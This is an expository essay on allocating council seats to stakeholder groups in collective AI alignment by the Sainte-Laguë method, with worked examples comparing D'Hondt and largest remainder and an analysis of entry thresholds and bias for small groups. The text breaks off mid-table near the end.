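# Allocating seats to stakeholder groups in collective AI alignment by the Sainte-Laguë method, and whether small groups get a voice

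## Seats in a body that decides how an AI model behaves

The Sainte-Laguë method divides a fixed number of seats among groups in proportion to their size. Several countries use it to turn votes into seats in parliament. It is also a natural candidate for allocating seats in a deliberative body, a council or assembly whose members discuss and then decide rules for an AI model's behaviour. Such bodies are a newer kind of institution and so far exist mostly as proposals. If their seats go to stakeholder groups according to size, fractions have to be rounded to whole seats. Rounding barely affects a large group's share, but it can determine whether a very small group gets a seat at all.

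At present these decisions lie almost entirely with the companies that build the models.

### How a developer sets a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. It can then imitate almost any writer, pleasant or not, so its developer trains it further to narrow what it does. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers pick the better of two answers from the model, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they picked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this as the industry's standard method when it presented its own alternative, Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution". The model learns from answers revised to fit those principles, and then an AI grader, instead of a paid worker, judges which of two answers fits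 them better.

The two methods differ greatly in what they mean for who decides. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, point out that human comparisons leave the values unstated and carry over the biases of whoever made them, while people can read, cite and argue with a document. A council can also amend a document clause by clause, but it can't do much with a file of comparisons.

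OpenAI has a document of this sort too, the Model Spec, with hard rules that users cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose changes, and dozens of people have contributed text. Public feedback has led to many changes, but OpenAI staff from several departments approve the final version. Anthropic works in much the same way. The political theorist Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with input from the model itself and a few outside experts.

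"Collective alignment" is OpenAI's name for research that gathers many people's views on how its models should behave. The term also fits the wider effort by several companies and nonprofits to let people outside a developer shape the values its models follow.

### What collective alignment has done so far

In the best-documented early attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a survey company recruited adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The organizers then used two screening questions to admit only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because pilots without the screening had produced off-topic statements. The sample therefore represented only Americans who were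 already paying attention to AI.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Its software groups voters with similar opinions. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained, which the researchers had to merge before using them for training.

Polis found two opinion groups, and Anthropic kept only the statements that had enough support in both. The smaller group could therefore block a statement however outnumbered it was, which gave it more power than a proportional share of seats would. A minority too small or too scattered to form its own group had no such protection. The researchers also removed duplicate statements, so an idea counted once no matter how many people proposed it. They acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would, in a sense, have preserved majority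 opinion better, and were not sure they had chosen correctly.

Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and one on its own. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotype bias on all nine social dimensions in the test, and markedly less on disability. That constitution included a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. No one had reserved a place for this minority's interest, and it was included because enough other people agreed with it. A group whose concerns are less popular can't count on that agreement.

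*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how far a public process binds an AI developer. At level 0 the developer decides alone. At level 1 a public process informs the developer, which can use or ignore the result. At level 2 the result takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand, and at level 3 the developer has no veto. The next level also removes the developer's control over when such processes happen, and the top level removes its control over how they work. The paper tentatively places the 2023 exercise at level 1. One clause from the public constitution did reach a deployed Claude model. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* judges the exercise more harshly, because the constitution fed into only parts of one training stage and participants had no say over the rest of the model's development.

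The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists four other pilots from the same year. In one, members of the US public ranked the risks of language models for OpenAI. Others involved policymakers from the White House's Summit for Democracy, Taiwan's digital ministry and Creative Commons, the licensing organisation. The announced uses were mostly level 1. The risk ranking, for instance, was to inform OpenAI's model evaluations and release criteria. The Collective Intelligence Project has since built a toolkit, described in its *Community Models*, that lets any community write a constitution for an open model. Groups enjoyed the writing, but the organisation found that few people kept using the resulting chatbots.

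For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on touchy subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers used the disagreements to propose amendments to the Spec, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. This is again level 1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues.

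The 2025 work also deliberately looked for preferences that the crowd shared, and left disagreement for later research. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI staff published in January 2026, partly addressed that gap. It released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers, which the same participants had written or rated across 986 prompts. One version of the dataset keeps the conflicting criteria. The other keeps at most four criteria per prompt that are popular and compatible with one another, and the researchers say this version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the participant pool.

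The scoring rule that Hitzig and colleagues use for the fuller version of the dataset in effect sets how much large groups count relative to small ones. The rule multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. At the same average rating, a criterion with sixteen raters therefore gets only twice the weight of a criterion with one, so a lone participant's criterion gets far more than proportional weight. In a check with 982 raters, some of them new, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time with either version of the dataset. Hitzig and colleagues add that the criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI, so the results do not commit the company to anything.

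Other exercises have involved more people, but their results were no more binding. According to Landemore, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries took part in Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, and more than 1,000 took part in each of two later Meta forums on generative AI. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's AI forums at level 1 as well. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users within a week.

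### Three ways to fill a body

A survey of 1,000 people will include about ten members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. A body that has to argue over wording and reach decisions must be much smaller. In a council of 25, the same group's proportional share is a quarter of a seat, so how the organisers fill the seats matters a great deal.

A body that decides how an AI model behaves can draw its members by lot, as most citizens' assemblies do. The most concrete recent proposal of this kind is the "People's AI Constitution Council", which the legal scholar Frazier (2026) sketched in June in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A hundred randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000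 signatures, and would draft none themselves. A developer would have to train its models to one of the three only if it wanted federal contracts. That condition would give the council more leverage than any exercise to date has had.

Frazier's council reserves no seats for groups. It is meant to be representative, but if the lottery alone fills the 100 places, a group with 1 percent of the population has about a 37 percent chance of having no member. Frazier also gives no voting rule for choosing the three constitutions. If each were chosen by a simple majority vote, the same majority could pick all three.

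Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, also calls for a citizens' assembly, which would be global, reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Organisers of such assemblies can correct imbalances from random selection with quotas, such as a set number of places per region. But with few places to share out, a region's proportional share may not be a whole number, so organisers again have to decide how to round it.

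Another option is to let in whoever wants to take part, which requires no rule for dividing seats. Facebook once put some of its policies to a vote of its users, but Frazier recalls that the effort failed because of low turnout. Landemore's plan for a global AI constitution also starts with something close to open participation, a consultation through chatbots that already reach hundreds of millions of people. She accepts that those who answer may not be representative. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* provides some evidence for this worry. It notes that some of the teams OpenAI funded found online recruits more optimistic about AI than other people, and more enthusiastic about how models behave.

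Organisers can also name the groups in advance and give each of them seats. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes something close to this, with seven categories of participant: technical practitioners, academic researchers, democratic representatives, civil society organisations, industry, affected communities and international partners. These groups would hold formal decision-making power, including vetoes, for high-risk uses of AI. Sahoo and Chhawacharia do not say how many seats each category would have, and they list how to identify legitimate community representatives among the gaps in their framework. Beltoft and colleagues do give numbers. They simulate a committee of 50 with a fixed split between developers and citizens, but they choose the citizens by lot.

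Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) come closest to the underlying question in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They treat building an AI system as a series of collective decisions, from whether to build it to what to train it for, and argue that the weights of stakeholder groups may need to change from one decision to the next. They argue that people should set those weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, but this leaves open how the weights would be converted into council seats. Other research, such as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), covers proportional influence over training, but it concerns how preferences shape a model rather than who sits on a council.

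No known AI developer, assembly or published proposal allocates seats by the Sainte-Laguë method. The following account of how the method behaves is therefore based on mathematics and experience with elections, and applying it to AI councils is an inference.

Seats for groups are the only one of the three ways to fill a body that calls for an apportionment rule, and only if the seats are allocated in proportion to the groups' sizes rather than one per group. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How computer scientists study the allocation of parliamentary seats* explains that rounding is unavoidable because seats come in whole numbers, and that small changes in the votes or in the number of seats can have surprising effects.

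### An example council

A *group* is a set of people who count as one claimant to seats because they share a stake, an identity or a set of values. We treat the boundaries between groups as fixed for now, although who draws them is a hard question. A group's *share* is its fraction of all the people represented. Its *ideal claim* is that share multiplied by the total number of seats, which is the number of seats it would get if seats were divisible. Its *representation ratio* is its share of the seats divided by its share of the people, or equivalently, the number of seats it gets divided by its ideal claim. A ratio of 1 means exact proportionality, and 0 means the group has no seat.

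The table describes an invented council with 25 seats for 1,000 people in eight groups. The last two columns give each group's representation ratio if its ideal claim is rounded down or up to a whole number of seats.

| Group | People | Share | Ideal claim | Ratio, rounded down | Ratio, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 | 41.0% | 10.25 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| B | 270 | 27.0% | 6.75 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
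| C | 150 | 15.0% | 3.75 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| D | 70 | 7.0% | 1.75 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| E | 40 | 4.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 26 | 2.6% | 0.65 | 0 | 1.54 |
| G | 22 | 2.2% | 0.55 | 0 | 1.82 |
| H | 12 | 1.2% | 0.30 | 0 | 3.33 |

The whole-number parts of the groups' claims account for 21 seats: ten for A, six for B, three for C and one each for D and E. Four seats remain, and seven groups are still owed a fraction of a seat. A ends up close to its proportional share with or without another seat, but F, G and H cannot, because each gets either no seat or at least 1.5 times its proportional share. B, C and D also have a reasonable claim to any seat that goes to one of these three.

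Groups E to H together have 100 people, a tenth of the total, so their proportional share is two and a half seats. Depending on the rule, they could get one seat between them, if only E gets in, or four, if all of them do.

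## How the Sainte-Laguë sequence hands out seats

The Sainte-Laguë method fills a council one seat at a time. Each group's quotient is its number of people divided by 1 if it has no seat yet, by 3 if it has one, by 5 if it has two, and so on through the odd numbers. The group with the largest quotient takes the next seat and moves on to its next divisor.

In the example council, A takes the first seat with a quotient of 410, which then drops to 410/3, or 136.7. This puts B (270) and C (150) ahead of A, and they take the second and third seats. The small groups get seats much later, with E taking the 12th, F the 19th and G the 23rd. The 25th and last seat is C's fourth, with a quotient of 150/7, or 21.43. B narrowly misses a seventh seat with 270/13, or 20.77, and H is far behind with 12.

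### The same seats by ordinary rounding

Dividing by the odd numbers is equivalent to ordinary rounding. We can get the same allocation by dividing each group's size by a common divisor, the number of people per seat, and rounding to the nearest whole number. If this gives too many seats in total, we raise the divisor, and if it gives too few, we lower it.

In the example, dividing 1,000 people by 25 seats gives a first divisor of 40 people per seat. Dividing each group's size by 40 gives its ideal claim, but rounding these claims produces 26 seats, one too many. Raising the divisor to 42 lowers B's result from 6.75 to 6.43, which rounds down to 6. No other group's rounding changes, so the total is 25.

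To see why the two procedures always agree, take any number *c* between the last winning quotient and the best losing one, and use 2*c* as the common divisor. A group of *p* people that ends up with *s* seats won its last seat with the quotient p/(2s − 1) and failed to win another with p/(2s + 1). So

p/(2s − 1) > c > p/(2s + 1),

which rearranges to

s − ½ < p/(2c) < s + ½.

The group's size divided by 2*c* is therefore within half a seat of *s*, and rounds to *s*. For a group with no seats, only the second half of the inequality applies, which is enough. *Algorithms for Proportional Representation in Parliament in Divisor and Multiplicative Form* (Rojas, 2023) gives essentially this proof. In the example, *c* can be anything between 20.77 and 21.43, so any common divisor from about 41.6 to 42.8 gives the same council.

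The American senator Daniel Webster proposed the rounding version of the method in 1832 for dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and Congress first used it in 1842. André Sainte-Laguë, a teacher at a lycée in Douai, arrived at the odd-number version in 1910 while working on elections. In 1980 Hans Schepers, who ran the data-processing group of the German parliament, the Bundestag, rediscovered the method while looking for a rule that disadvantaged small parties less than D'Hondt. The Bundestag has filled its committees this way since 1980, according to *Sainte-Laguë/Schepers*, an explainer from Germany's federal election authority, the Bundeswahlleiterin. Germany has also used the method for federal and European elections since 2009, and eight of its states use it for their own parliaments. Latvia and New Zealand use it too, and Norway and Sweden use versions with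 a larger first divisor.

### Three methods, three councils

The D'Hondt method works in the same way but divides by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its rounding form always rounds down, so it needs a smaller common divisor to fill the council (34.5 works here). The largest-remainder method gives each group the whole-number part of its ideal claim, then gives the leftover seats to the groups with the largest fractions, without adjusting a common divisor.

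| Group | People | Ideal claim | People ÷ 42 | Sainte-Laguë | D'Hondt | Largest remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 | 10.25 | 9.76 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 270 | 6.75 | 6.43 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 150 | 3.75 | 3.57 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 70 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 40 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 26 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 22 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 12 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
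| Total | 1,000 | 25.00 | 23.81 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Groups C, D, E and H get the same number of seats under all three methods. The methods differ only in whether F and G get seats, and whether A or B gets fewer as a result. The four smallest groups, which have a combined claim to two and a half seats, get three under Sainte-Laguë, two under largest remainder and one under D'Hondt.

Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016) work through a smaller case with the same pattern in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*. Four parties with 48, 39, 7 and 6 percent of the votes share ten seats. D'Hondt gives the two small parties no seats, largest remainder gives one of them a seat, and Sainte-Laguë gives them a seat each.

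G, with a claim of 0.55, gets a seat ahead of B, which is three quarters of a seat short of its own claim, because the divisor rose from 40 to 42 people per seat. Raising the divisor cuts every group's result by the same percentage, here just under 5 percent. That is about a third of a seat for B and less than three hundredths of a seat for G. When rounding hands out too many seats, large groups are therefore the most likely to lose one.

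### What the method optimises

Whether this is fair depends on how one measures unfairness. Sainte-Laguë (1910), in *La représentation proportionnelle et la méthode des moindres carrés*, measured it for each voter. In the example, each person is entitled to a thousandth of the 25 seats, or 0.025 of a seat, but a member of a group with *p* people and *s* seats gets *s/p* of a seat. Sainte-Laguë squared the difference for each person, as physicists do with errors of measurement, and looked for the allocation with the smallest total.

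Multiplied out, that total is the sum of s²/p over all groups, minus a constant. Every square is a sum of odd numbers: s² = 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2s − 1). A group's first seat therefore adds 1/p to the total, its second adds 3/p, and its third adds 5/p. These amounts rise within each group, so the total is smallest when the 25 seats go to the 25 smallest amounts across all groups. The reciprocals of those amounts are the 25 largest values of p/1, p/3, p/5 and so on.

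This quantity is proportional to the sum over groups of (seats − ideal claim)² divided by the ideal claim. It is also proportional to the sum over people of the squared distance between their group's representation ratio and 1. In the example, the sum over groups is 1.00 for Sainte-Laguë, 1.11 for largest remainder and 1.62 for D'Hondt.

A pairwise version needs no squares. Suppose one group has *s* seats for *p* people, and a worse-represented group has *t* seats for *r* people. Moving a seat from the first to the second narrows the gap in seats per person only if

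(t + 1)/r − (s − 1)/p < s/p − t/r,

which rearranges to r/(2t + 1) > p/(2s − 1). But r/(2t + 1) is a quotient that lost and p/(2s − 1) is one that won, so this can't happen. No transfer between any two groups makes them more equal. G and B show it in numbers. G has 45.5 seats per thousand people and B has 22.2, a gap of 23.3. If G's seat went to B, the figures would be 0 and 25.9, and the gap would be wider.

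Sainte-Laguë noted that other measures of error lead to other methods. Minimising the largest over-representation of any voter gives D'Hondt, and minimising the sum of squared errors, with one error per party instead of one per voter, gives largest remainder. He rejected largest remainder because it treats a party of one voter like a party of 30,000. Niemeyer and Niemeyer (2015), in *Apportionment Methods*, favour it, partly because it simultaneously minimises a family of error measures, including the sum of the absolute differences between seats and claims.

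Whether G should keep its seat depends on whether an error of half a seat matters equally in every group. If it does, the seat should go to B, because B's error would shrink from 0.75 to 0.25 while G's would grow only from 0.45 to 0.55. If errors count per person, G keeps the seat, because half a seat matters far more to G's 22 people than to B's 270. The second view seems better suited to a council meant to represent people, but this is a choice about values that mathematics can't settle.

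Squaring also gives a lot of weight to extreme errors, such as a group getting no seat or three times its share. Sainte-Laguë knew the objection to this from physics, where people often throw out an extreme measurement as a likely mistake. He answered that nobody has the right to disregard a category of voters on any pretext.

The method also satisfies near quota, which means that no seat can move from one group to another and bring both closer to their ideal claims. Such a move would require the giver to be more than half a seat above its claim and the receiver more than half a seat below. But then the receiver's next quotient would be larger than the quotient that won the giver its last seat, so the receiver would already have that seat. D'Hondt violates near quota in the example, since moving A's eleventh seat to F would bring both closer to their claims. Largest remainder satisfies it,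 but Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Lower Quota* that Sainte-Laguë is the only divisor method that does.

### When the council grows or admits a new group

The largest remainder method can produce strange results if a council adds seats after its first year or recognises a group that its founders overlooked.

If the example council grew to 34 seats, H's claim would be 0.408, and under largest remainder it would win the last leftover seat. With 35 seats, H's claim would rise to 0.42, but B and D would both have fractions of 0.45, so they would each gain a seat and H would lose its only one. This is called the Alabama paradox because, after the 1880 US census, a clerk calculated that Alabama would get 8 seats in a House of 299 and 7 in a House of 300.

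Under Sainte-Laguë, no group loses a seat when the council grows, because a larger council continues the same sequence. In the example, a 26th seat would go to B. H would have to wait for the 42nd seat, but would then keep it however large the council became. Jones, Ohlinger and Wilson (2025), in *Sequential Apportionments from Stationary Divisor Methods*, point out that the order is also useful in itself, as in Northern Ireland, where the D'Hondt order decides which party picks the next ministry.

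Niemeyer and Niemeyer give an example of the new-party paradox. Three parties with 320, 238 and 79 votes share 37 seats, and largest remainder gives them 18, 14 and 5. A fourth party then joins with 17 votes, and the parliament adds one seat for it. The new party gets one seat, but the others now have 19, 14 and 4, so the largest party gains a seat and the third loses one, although their votes haven't changed. Sainte-Laguë gives 18, 14 and 5 before the fourth party joins, and 18, 14, 5 and 1 afterwards. Which of two parties has the larger quotient depends only on those two parties. Janson (2011) explains in *Asymptotic Bias of Some Election Methods* that any two parties therefore divide their joint seats exactly as they would if the method were applied to them alone.

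Niemeyer and Niemeyer object to calling these results paradoxes. They argue that a new party or an extra seat changes everyone's exact claim, so the leftover seats should be open to redistribution. Their position is consistent, but it would still be hard to explain to H why it gets no seat on a bigger council when its claim has gone up.

### The price of consistency

Largest remainder has the advantage of always satisfying the quota rule, under which a group must get its ideal claim rounded either down or up. Sainte-Laguë usually satisfies the rule but doesn't guarantee it.

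According to the American Mathematical Society's summary of the classic results, only a divisor method can ensure that a group that has grown never loses a seat to a group that has shrunk, but no divisor method guarantees quota, whatever its sequence of divisors. Varshney (2026), in *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible for apportionment*, recently found that Sainte-Laguë satisfies both conditions with three claimants, but that no deterministic rule does with four or more, provided that the condition on growth also covers comparisons between bodies of different sizes. The proof doesn't cover bodies that guarantee every claimant a seat, but the result does apply to a council of eight groups without such a guarantee.

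Niemeyer and Niemeyer show how bad a violation can get. Eight parties compete for 51 seats on a town council. The largest has an ideal claim of exactly 26, a majority. The others have claims of 7.96, 5.84, 4.78, 3.72, 1.60, 0.56 and 0.54, all of which round up. Rounding gives 53 seats, two too many, and as the divisor rises the largest party loses both, which leaves it with 24 seats and no majority.

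With other results for the smaller parties, the same claim of 26 can produce 28 seats. A small change in claims can also move several seats at once. In another of their examples, one huge party and four tiny ones compete for 68 seats. When each tiny party's claim is just above half a seat, all four win a seat and the large party gets 64. When their claims are just below half a seat, the large party gets all 68, although its own claim has risen by only 0.165 of a seat.

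The small groups can't fall outside their own quotas. Janson shows that under Sainte-Laguë with *m* groups, only a group with a share of at least 1/(m − 2) can do so. With eight groups that threshold is one sixth, so only A and B are at risk, and their risk is low. For the two largest parties in Sweden's parliament after the 2010 election, each with about 30 percent of the vote among eight parties, Janson calculated a probability of about 0.0009 each. The same formula gives a little under 1 percent for a group of A's size, although it is only an approximation for a council with as few as 25 seats. Moravian University's *Webster's method*, a textbook chapter, reports that the method would have stayed within quota in every apportionment of the US House so far.

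These records are a somewhat optimistic guide to an AI council. Niemeyer and Niemeyer found that Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder would have allocated Bundestag seats differently in only two cases, but they note that Germany's explicit 5 percent threshold removes most of the small parties that cause trouble. Without the threshold, the choice of method matters much more. A council that wants to hear small groups would have no such threshold, and might have many groups with claims close to half a seat.

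A lost majority is at least easy to repair. If a party wins more than half the votes but not more than half the seats, German federal law gives it extra seats until it has a majority of one. A council could adopt the same rule if it accepts that its size will occasionally change.

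## How large a group must be to win its first seat

In the example council, G wins a seat with 22 people and H misses out with 12. The size a small group needs depends on the sizes of all the other groups, because it has to beat the larger groups' next quotients. But a group whose share is below the inclusion threshold can never win a seat, and a group whose share is above the higher exclusion threshold always wins at least one. These terms come from *Empirical Threshold of Representation* (1989).

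### The two entry thresholds

Take a council of *M* seats and *n* groups, and suppose that a group of *p* people has won exactly one seat. It won with the quotient p/1. Every other group, holding *s* seats, failed to win another with its size divided by 2s + 1, so it has at most (2s + 1)p people. The other n − 1 groups hold M − 1 seats between them, so together they have at most (2(M − 1) + (n − 1))p people. Adding the group's own *p* people gives a total of at most (2M + n − 2)p. The group's share is therefore at least

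1/(2M + n − 2).

Now suppose that the group has won nothing. Every other group with *s* seats won its last one with its size divided by 2s − 1, and that quotient was at least *p*, so it has at least (2s − 1)p people. If all n − 1 of them have seats, they have at least (2M − (n − 1))p people in total. Adding *p* again, the share of a group without a seat is at most

1/(2M − n + 2).

This bound assumes that *M* is at least *n* − 1, so that every other group can have a seat. In a smaller council, at most *M* groups can have one, and the bound becomes 1/(*M* + 1).

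Lijphart and Gibberd (1977) proposed early formulas of this kind in *Thresholds and Payoffs in List Systems of Proportional Representation*. In *Thresholds of the Divisor Methods*, Palomares and Ramírez (2003) extended them to every divisor method and any number of seats. Pukelsheim (2016), in *Proportional Representation*, calls the upper threshold the "natural threshold". He notes that courts can use it when considering whether a parliament has so few seats that it unduly excludes weak parties.

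With 25 seats and eight groups, a group with less than 1/56 of the population (1.79 percent) can't win a seat, and a group with more than 1/44 (2.27 percent) is guaranteed one. In a population of 1,000, these thresholds are 17.9 and 22.7 people. H is too small to win a seat, F is guaranteed one with 26 people, and G is just below the size that would guarantee it one.

G needed only 21 people, because the best losing quotient was B's 20.77. But suppose A had 420 people, B 250, C 160 and D 70, while E, F and H had 26 each and G still had 22. A, B, C and D would win ten, six, four and two seats, and E, F and H would win one each, which would fill the council and leave G without a seat. A's quotient for its tenth seat would be 420/19, or 22.1, just above G's quotient of 22 for its first.

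In Canada's 2015 election, one candidate won a single-seat constituency with 34.7 percent of the vote and another lost a different one with the same share, because the opposition was more fragmented in the first (Bailey 2026, *How Many Votes Does It Take for a Party to Win*). Bailey suggests using an "effective threshold", the share that gives a party an even chance of a seat. Under Sainte-Laguë, a rough equivalent is half of one seat's proportional share, or 1/(2M) for a council of M seats, which is 2 percent when M is 25. Both exact thresholds approach this value as the council grows.

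| Seats | 8 groups: possible from | 8 groups: certain above | 31 groups: possible from | 31 groups: certain above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.79% | 2.27% | 1.27% | 3.85% |
| 50 | 0.94% | 1.06% | 0.78% | 1.41% |
| 100 | 0.49% | 0.52% | 0.44% | 0.58% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.23% | 0.27% |

Doubling the council's size roughly halves both thresholds. Laakso (1979), in *The Maximum Distortion and the Problem of the First Divisor*, observed that the lower threshold also falls as the number of parties rises. The upper threshold rises, however, so adding groups gives a tiny group a better chance of a seat but makes a seat less certain for a somewhat larger one. Each additional rival can gain or lose up to about half a seat in rounding, and whether a small group wins a seat depends on the combined effect of this rounding.

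The *Report on the Thresholds and other Features of Electoral Systems* objects that lawmakers can't use such formulas without knowing in advance how many parties will compete. This matters less for a council whose organisers name the groups beforehand. If the list might still grow, the organisers can use 1/(M + 1) instead, since a group above that share is guaranteed a seat however many other groups there are. In a council of 25 this is 3.85 percent, so E is guaranteed a seat with its 4 percent. The report also uses this more cautious formula, and calls the number of seats "critical".

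The thresholds also show how differently the three methods treat small groups. The D'Hondt figures follow from Pukelsheim's general formula, and the largest remainder figures follow from limits Janson proved on how far a group's seats can differ from its claim under that method.

| Method (25 seats, 8 groups) | Seat possible from | Seat certain above |
|---|---|---|
| Sainte-Laguë | 1.79% | 2.27% |
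| D'Hondt | 3.13% | 3.85% |
| Largest remainder | 0.50% | 3.50% |

Under D'Hondt, F, G and H cannot win a seat, whatever the sizes of the other groups. Under largest remainder, each of the three could win one but is not guaranteed to. Sainte-Laguë has the narrowest range of group sizes for which winning a seat depends on the sizes of the other groups, which is useful to organisers who want to tell a group beforehand whether it will have a seat.

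### How rough proportionality is at one seat

A group that only just wins a seat has a claim to about half a seat, so its representation ratio is about 2, while a group that only just misses has a ratio of 0. As a group with one seat grows, its ratio falls to about 0.67 before it wins a second seat at a claim of about one and a half seats. A group with ten seats has a ratio between about 0.95 and 1.05.

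In the example, G (1.82) and F (1.54) are in the upper part of the range for groups with one seat, while H is at 0.

A small group's error is typically no larger than a large group's in seats, but it is larger as a share of the group's claim. By Janson's formula, which is exact only for very large councils, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.41 of a seat for a group of A's size, or 4 percent of its claim, and about 0.29 of a seat for a group of E's size, or 29 percent of its claim.

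Pukelsheim shows the effect on a larger scale with Germany's 2014 election to the European Parliament, in which 25 parties competed for 96 seats with no explicit threshold. By the formulas, a party with less than 0.47 percent of the vote could not win a seat, and one with more than 0.59 percent was certain to. Seven parties won exactly one seat each. The largest, the Freie Wähler, had 428,800 votes and a ratio of seat share to vote share of 0.71, while the smallest, Die PARTEI, had 184,709 votes and a ratio of 1.66. The eleven parties that won no seats had 512,442 votes in total, a proportional share of about 1.7 seats.

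### What "unbiased" means

Mathematicians often describe Sainte-Laguë as unbiased, meaning unbiased on average, which does not guarantee a small group a seat. What this implies for small groups depends on what one averages over.

In their 1982 book *Fair Representation*, Michel Balinski and Peyton Young compared groups by their seats per person. As Niemeyer and Niemeyer restate the idea, an allocation favours large groups if together they have more seats per person than the small ones. Balinski and Young call a method unbiased if, among all the populations that lead to the same seat numbers, large groups are favoured as often as small ones.

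Under Sainte-Laguë, a group with two seats has a size between 1.5 and 2.5 times the common divisor, and a group with four seats has a size between 3.5 and 4.5 times the divisor. Plotted against each other, these sizes fill a square, and the combinations where the larger group is exactly twice the size of the smaller form a straight line through its centre. Each group therefore has more seats relative to its size than the other in half of the cases. Under D'Hondt, the ranges are 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, and the smaller group has the advantage in only a quarter of the cases.

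A group with no seats can't benefit from this kind of balance, because it has zero seats per person and every group with a seat is always ahead of it. Balinski and Young's result therefore concerns fairness among groups that already have seats on the council.

*Seat biases of apportionment methods for proportional representation* (Schuster, Pukelsheim and colleagues, 2003) uses a different average, one that includes groups without seats. For the largest party, the second largest and so on, it averages the difference between the party's seats and its ideal claim over all possible divisions of the vote, treating each as equally likely. With three parties, D'Hondt gives the largest five seats too many over twelve elections, the middle party one too few and the smallest four too few. Under Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder, the averages are so close to zero that the researchers call both methods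 "practically unbiased". Results from 49 allocations in Bavaria and 143 in the Swiss canton of Solothurn agreed well with the theory. According to Pukelsheim (2017), in *Favoring Some at the Expense of Others*, Sainte-Laguë is the only unbiased method among those that always round at the same fraction.

The smallest party is an exception, with a slightly negative average. Schuster and colleagues explain that its worst outcome, winning no seat, dominates this average. They consider the effect too small to matter in practice. For eight groups and 25 seats, their approximate formula gives a loss of about a tenth of a seat.

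If all divisions are equally likely, the smallest of eight groups has on average 1/64 of the people, which is a claim to 0.39 of a seat. An average loss of a tenth of a seat is therefore about a quarter of its claim. Under the same assumption, the chance that the smallest of *n* groups has a share above *x* is (1 − nx)^(n − 1). Applying this formula to the two entry thresholds shows that the smallest of eight groups gets no seat in 66 to 75 percent of cases. In most of the other cases it gets more than its claim, and these gains largely offset the losses in the average.

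For the US House of Representatives, with 50 states and 435 seats, the formula predicts that the smallest state loses 0.23 of a seat on average. Schuster and colleagues found no such loss in the five censuses from 1960 to 2000, because even the smallest state was large enough to earn a seat.

Janson keeps the groups' sizes fixed and averages over council sizes instead. He proves that under Sainte-Laguë the error averages to zero for a group of any size, and that for a very small group it is spread evenly between half a seat too few and half a seat too many. But his average covers larger and larger councils without limit. H has no seat in any council of up to 41 seats and exactly one in councils of 42 to 125. Its errors from 42 to 125 roughly cancel out, so nothing makes up for its shortfall at the first 41 sizes. That shortfall only affects the average less and less as larger councils are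 included.

Both averages are useful to a group only if seats are allocated more than once. Schuster and colleagues mention repeated elections, several districts at once, or both. A party that narrowly misses a seat may win one at the next election, when its vote has changed. But the share of a stakeholder group defined by a certain disability or first language will probably change slowly, and a council usually has the same number of seats from one term to the next, so H would then get no seat in any term.

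The assumption that all divisions are equally likely is also open to doubt. Nybølle criticised it in 1922, using Danish election results from 1917. Schuster and colleagues reply that the assumption should be judged by whether its results fit real data, and for elections they do. There are no comparable data for stakeholder groups, whose sizes depend partly on who draws up the list. Schuster and colleagues also acknowledge that averages are hard to use in court, because a case concerns a single allocation and judges may not accept it as one typical case among many. An excluded group could likewise tell a council's organisers that averages don't justify its own exclusion.

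### Thirty scattered minorities

The thresholds can leave a large part of the population without a seat if it is split into many small groups, as when one group has 70 percent of the people and thirty others have 1 percent each.

| Seats | Large group's seats | Small groups with a seat | Large group's share of seats |
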